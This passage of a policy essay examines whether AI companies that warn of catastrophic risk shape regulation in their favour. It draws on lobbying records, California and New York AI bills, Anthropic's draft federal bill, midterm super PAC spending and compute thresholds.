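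She illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. Fabricated media have made it hard for people to agree on basic facts. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, who no longer trust them. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and household devices give hackers millions of ways into important networks. Then an AI-driven cyber attack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and disinformation prevents governments from working together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

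One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which disrupted economies everywhere within months. But the pandemic also shows that societies can recover from a crisis that spreads quickly. Her argument is weakest in explaining why recovery would become impossible. In her scenario, several crises strike together, which would make recovery harder, but she doesn't establish that the damage would be permanent.

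She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting problems. She answers that the complexity is real, so governments should monitor it, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread from one bank to another. She wants separate bodies to watch different parts of society and share what they find, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI. She accepts that researchers still need to learn which warning signs matter and test the idea with simulations.

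If she is right, some work on present harms also reduces existential risk. Better protection for power grids, for example, would help against criminals today and against the collapse she describes. This would weaken the distraction hypothesis, because fear of extinction would give a government a reason to deal with disinformation, insecure devices and mass unemployment.

It would not help everyone AI harms now. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks could contribute to a catastrophe. A wrongful arrest or a fake pornographic video can ruin someone's life whether or not it makes society more fragile. If officials ranked present harms by how much they added to the risk of collapse, harms like these could end up at the bottom of the list, which is the outcome the critics feared.

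## Do the companies that warn get the rules they want?

Governments that want to prevent a catastrophe have to decide what to require of AI companies, and the companies try to influence that decision. This influence is regulatory capture only if it produces rules that favour established companies and differ from what the public interest requires. If Congress copied a company's proposal because it was the best one available, the company would get the rules it wanted, but this would not be capture.

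Rules can favour established companies by being too strict for newcomers to meet or too weak to constrain anyone. Anthropic's critics usually have strict rules in mind, but social scientists now also count successful lobbying for weak rules as regulatory capture.

People disagree most about what the public interest requires. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may think a law that only requires disclosure favours the industry, while someone who finds the danger remote may think the same of a licensing requirement. Whether a rule counts as regulatory capture therefore depends partly on how great the danger is.

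### What policy experts said in 2024

Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for regulatory capture in US policy on general-purpose AI in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, which they presented at the AI ethics conference AIES in 2024. In January and February of that year, Wei conducted 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. The team did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

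| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose the race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners |
| Influence on academics | 10 | Funding university laboratories |
| Information management | 9 | Publishing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives |
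| Influence on the media | 7 | Sponsored articles |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Campaign money |

Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed attempts to use the rules against competitors. One of them, an economist, said that barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

The study's examples of agenda-setting are mostly arguments against regulation. One expert described executives telling officials that engineers who really understand AI aren't afraid of it, which is the opposite of an extinction warning. Another described companies holding workshops for officials on which risks matter most, which fits the critics' argument better.

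The experts also had doubts about companies that ask for regulation. A former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more.

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy. But there was little to capture, since no rules for general-purpose AI were in force. The sample was also small and not random, and the list of channels may have influenced the answers. The counts measure informed observers' concerns in early 2024, not each channel's effect on policy.

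### Lobbying budgets

Anthropic first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023. It spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, when Meta spent $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million, each a quarterly record for the company.

These add up to $5.79 million, but the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight reported $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) explains that the companies use different accounting methods, so their figures are not exactly comparable. Older technology companies still spend as much or more. Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

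The filings don't support the claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Anthropic and Nvidia both lobbied on export controls, but Anthropic wants to tighten them and they limit Nvidia's sales, so the two companies' budgets shouldn't be added together as money for one side.

In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, said more carefully that the companies were lobbying as much to deter regulation as to win government support for their industry. The filings are consistent with this, but they list the subjects of lobbying and rarely show what a company asked for.

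### Public support and private lobbying

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw the licence. A month later, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act. The company had argued in a September 2022 paper that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people might use it in high-risk ways.

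The two positions are more consistent than they look. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, published within a week of the hearing, asked for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but warned against applying similar standards to "technology far below this bar". OpenAI wanted strict rules for systems nobody had built and lighter ones for the products it was selling. This was convenient, because a licence requirement for future systems places no burden on the company until they exist, but someone who mainly fears superintelligence would recommend the same rules.

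OpenAI got part of what it wanted in Europe. The AI Act does not treat every general model as high-risk, but it imposes separate duties on the developers of general models. Wei and colleagues report that companies also tried to weaken those duties by seeking a broad exemption for open-source models and a higher compute threshold. Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the start-up Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted his company. In that case, a newcomer was seeking weaker rules, rather than an established company seeking stricter ones.

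American proposals give a better view of how four large developers act when a law might bind them.

| Company | California's SB 1047 (2024) | California's SB 53 (2025) | Federal override of state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Supported it | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws in 2025; its 2026 draft bill would override some |
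| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Google | Opposed it | No clear public position | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Meta | Opposed it | Called it a positive step after it passed | Funds campaigns against state regulation |
| Result | Vetoed | Became law | Congress has not passed it |

Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both signed the extinction statement. Their companies still opposed SB 1047, as did Meta, whose leaders had not signed. Signing a general warning evidently did not reliably predict whether a company would accept a binding law. The three companies got the veto they wanted, but some members of Congress and academic researchers had also opposed the bill, so it is hard to tell how much the companies influenced the outcome.

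OpenAI's main objection to SB 1047 was that such rules should be federal. But in March 2025 it proposed that the federal government shield companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. That would have removed the state rules without replacing them with compulsory federal ones.

Two months later the House of Representatives voted to ban state AI regulation for ten years. Dario Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push to stop states*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, which shows that the companies that wanted to override state laws had not captured Congress.

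SB 53 is the closest example of a law that passed with the support of a company that warns. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* quotes Anthropic's explanation that powerful AI "won’t wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei later wrote that his company had focused on transparency laws because few politicians at the time would consider anything stronger. But SB 53 also fits the former staffer's suspicion, since Anthropic had published its own safety policy two years before the law required one.

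In New York, the industry may have succeeded in weakening a law. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, would have prohibited the release of high-risk models. While Governor Kathy Hochul was deciding whether to sign it, a political group funded by AI investors began campaigning against its sponsor, Alex Bores. Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. The timing is consistent with regulatory capture, but Hochul may also have wanted to spare companies two different sets of state rules.

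### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a federal bill it had drafted. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack, or a model evading its developer's control.

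Under the draft bill described in Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI companies. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. Only the department could then seek to suspend the model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

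The numbers in the draft match SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. California uses them to determine which dangers a company must plan for and disclose, while the draft uses them to determine when the government may stop a model. A high threshold makes sense for planning and disclosure, because it keeps companies from having to write a plan for every minor fault, but it is harder to defend for an emergency power.

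The draft is also narrower than California's SB 53. The draft requires an imminent risk, while SB 53 requires a "material" one. SB 53's definition includes chemical and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could not act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that fraud would not count. Anthropic's own comparisons strengthen this objection. In June Amodei had likened AI to cars, aircraft and medicines, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). American regulators can order the recall of a car with a dangerous defect without waiting for a risk of 50 deaths.

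A high threshold has some merit, though. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will play some part in a few deaths, as cars and telephones do, and a government that could withdraw it after any one of those deaths would have almost unlimited power over the company. Victims of smaller harms could still sue, and other laws against fraud would still apply.

The word "imminent" could be a bigger obstacle than the threshold of 50. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing 10,000 deaths. The expected loss is 100 lives, twice the threshold, but a judge might not call such an unlikely event imminent. A model that helped build a dangerous successor a year later would be even harder to stop, although this is the danger Amodei's essays stress most.

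Anthropic would also benefit from the draft bill's limits on who can intervene. In June, the US government halted two of the company's models with export controls that it kept in place for 18 days, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Under the draft, officials would have needed a judge's order. This requirement would protect the company from arbitrary decisions, which is a legitimate aim, but it could also delay action in an emergency.

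Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it offered more than other leading developers had. But he thought it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte that would let the government halt dangerous models. If the industry were capturing Congress, it would want its own draft to replace that bill. Neither has passed so far.

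### The proposals of 30 November

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for legislation: risk assessments, compulsory testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and limits on the pace of frontier development in general. They go further than the October draft in several ways.

| | June 2026 | October draft | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
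| When the government may block a model | If it fails to meet high safety standards | If it poses an imminent risk above the threshold | If its risk is unacceptable, including before training or internal use |
| State laws | Stay unless Congress passes something at least as strict | Federal law overrides some rules on disclosure, audits and incidents | States may go further in most areas |

Anthropic's June position, as described by Quartz (2026), allows a federal law to override state laws if the federal law is strong enough. Whether the company contradicted itself in October therefore depends on how strong its draft was. After the leak, one of its senior lobbyists promised to revise the part on state laws, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

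The sequence supports Wei and colleagues' observation that companies are often less keen on regulation in private than in public. The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that Anthropic is capturing its regulators, because industries usually shape rules slowly and out of sight, while people are debating AI in the open. But the public could debate this draft only because somebody leaked it.

Amodei considers two methods for the fifth principle. A law could cap the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable, or it could forbid them to train and use models above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second and would let an agency set the levels. He also wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with the law. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would instead have given developers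 some protection in lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their models.

Keeping liability counts against the idea that Anthropic wants regulation to protect itself. The speed limit does too, because it would constrain the companies that use AI most heavily in their own research, including Anthropic. But the same limit could help the leading companies stay ahead. If every company has to wait 90 days between generations of models, a rival three months behind can't use self-improvement to overtake them.

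Critics worry more about who would carry out the inspections. Hot Air argues that the evaluators would come from a network of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. It offers no proof that Anthropic controls the evaluators, but the concern is reasonable. An evaluator who depends on a company for fees, or on funders close to it for grants, may hesitate to fail its model. Public funding and random assignment of evaluators would reduce that risk.

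The blogger thezvi, who wants stricter rules than Amodei does, worries, by contrast, that companies would find the tests too easy. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. He also reports that evaluators inside the companies have not received the full access that company staff have, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

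A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

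OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders can't check. A company that chooses the measure can influence the rules before anyone writes them, which is one form of the agenda-setting the experts described in 2024.

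The proposal relies on agreement among the developers and gives governments no particular role. But OpenAI had spent the previous quarter lobbying for antitrust protection so that competitors could share information. Because OpenAI needs that protection from the government, Congress could demand compulsory safety rules in return.

Neither company is close to getting the rules it wants. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for Amodei's ideas outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects more interest once Democrats control Congress in January, though the White House may still resist.

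### Campaign money in the midterms

Companies and their leaders also tried to influence who would write the rules by giving to *super PACs*, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on US elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two largest networks devoted to AI took opposite sides. Except for the donors, the table uses Bloomberg's figures, which appear in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) names some of the donors.

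| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic and other supporters of AI safety |
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

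Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed had safe seats, which makes its 85 per cent success rate less impressive. Most of those in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. One was Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost despite more than $4 million in support.

Public First also had an expensive failure. Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, lost his primary in June although the group spent nearly twice as much supporting him as its rival spent opposing him. The defeat still damaged the winning side, because OpenAI's employees were so angry that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future.

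Both networks then became much less active. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports The Intercept's calculation that they put $50.7 million into primaries but only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general elections. Public opinion had turned against the industry, and two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

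Campaign spending doesn't guarantee a politician's support, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then endorsed state AI regulation.

The lobbying figures leave out most of Anthropic's political spending. The company gave $40 million of the $80 million that Public First's main fund had raised before the election, about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. The money helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to spend this way, but one that wanted an ally to write the rules might.

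Opponents of regulation have an advantage even when they spend less. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block one. A company that wants to keep the current rules therefore has to persuade far fewer people than one that wants a new law.

### Who the thresholds exempt

Strict rules can protect established companies only if those rules apply to newcomers. Two hypothetical start-ups each have $50 million in annual revenue. The first trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The second, which has rich investors, spends $150 million of its $400 million research budget to train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

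| Rules | Who must comply | First start-up | Second start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the riskiest models | Normally above 10²⁵ operations | Covered | Covered |
| SB 1047, vetoed | Above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Exempt | Covered |
| SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue | Exempt | Lighter duties |
| Anthropic's June framework | Above 10²⁵ operations, plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending | Exempt | Exempt |

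The European rules apply to smaller developers than the others do, and no AI company wrote them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) links Anthropic's framework to the October draft. The framework exempts both start-ups, so it would be a poor way to burden small competitors.

The exemptions could also leave out dangerous models. Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the risk its models pose, so the second start-up's model could be as dangerous as a large company's. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. Under SB 53, such a company could train a frontier model and still avoid the full duties. Anthropic's research-spending test would cover it once it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

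Efficient developers can escape the thresholds too. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model, published in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The thresholds therefore did not keep out one of the American companies' best-known new rivals.

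Reliable figures for the cost of compliance are scarce. The European Commission estimated in 2021 that the AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000, or about 4 per cent, to the cost of a high-risk system worth €170,000, not counting the cost of checking that it complied. That estimate covered products such as hiring software, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of testing a frontier model. Under SB 53, the main cost is probably staff time for writing safety plans and reporting incidents, which is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

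The law is more likely to affect competition among the large companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety policies and testing teams, so requiring both adds little to their costs. A large rival that had neither would have to create them. This would give the companies that warn a modest advantage, but it would also make their rival's models safer. A critic who calls this capture would have to show that the required tests do little for the public, or that the companies had kept out stricter ones.
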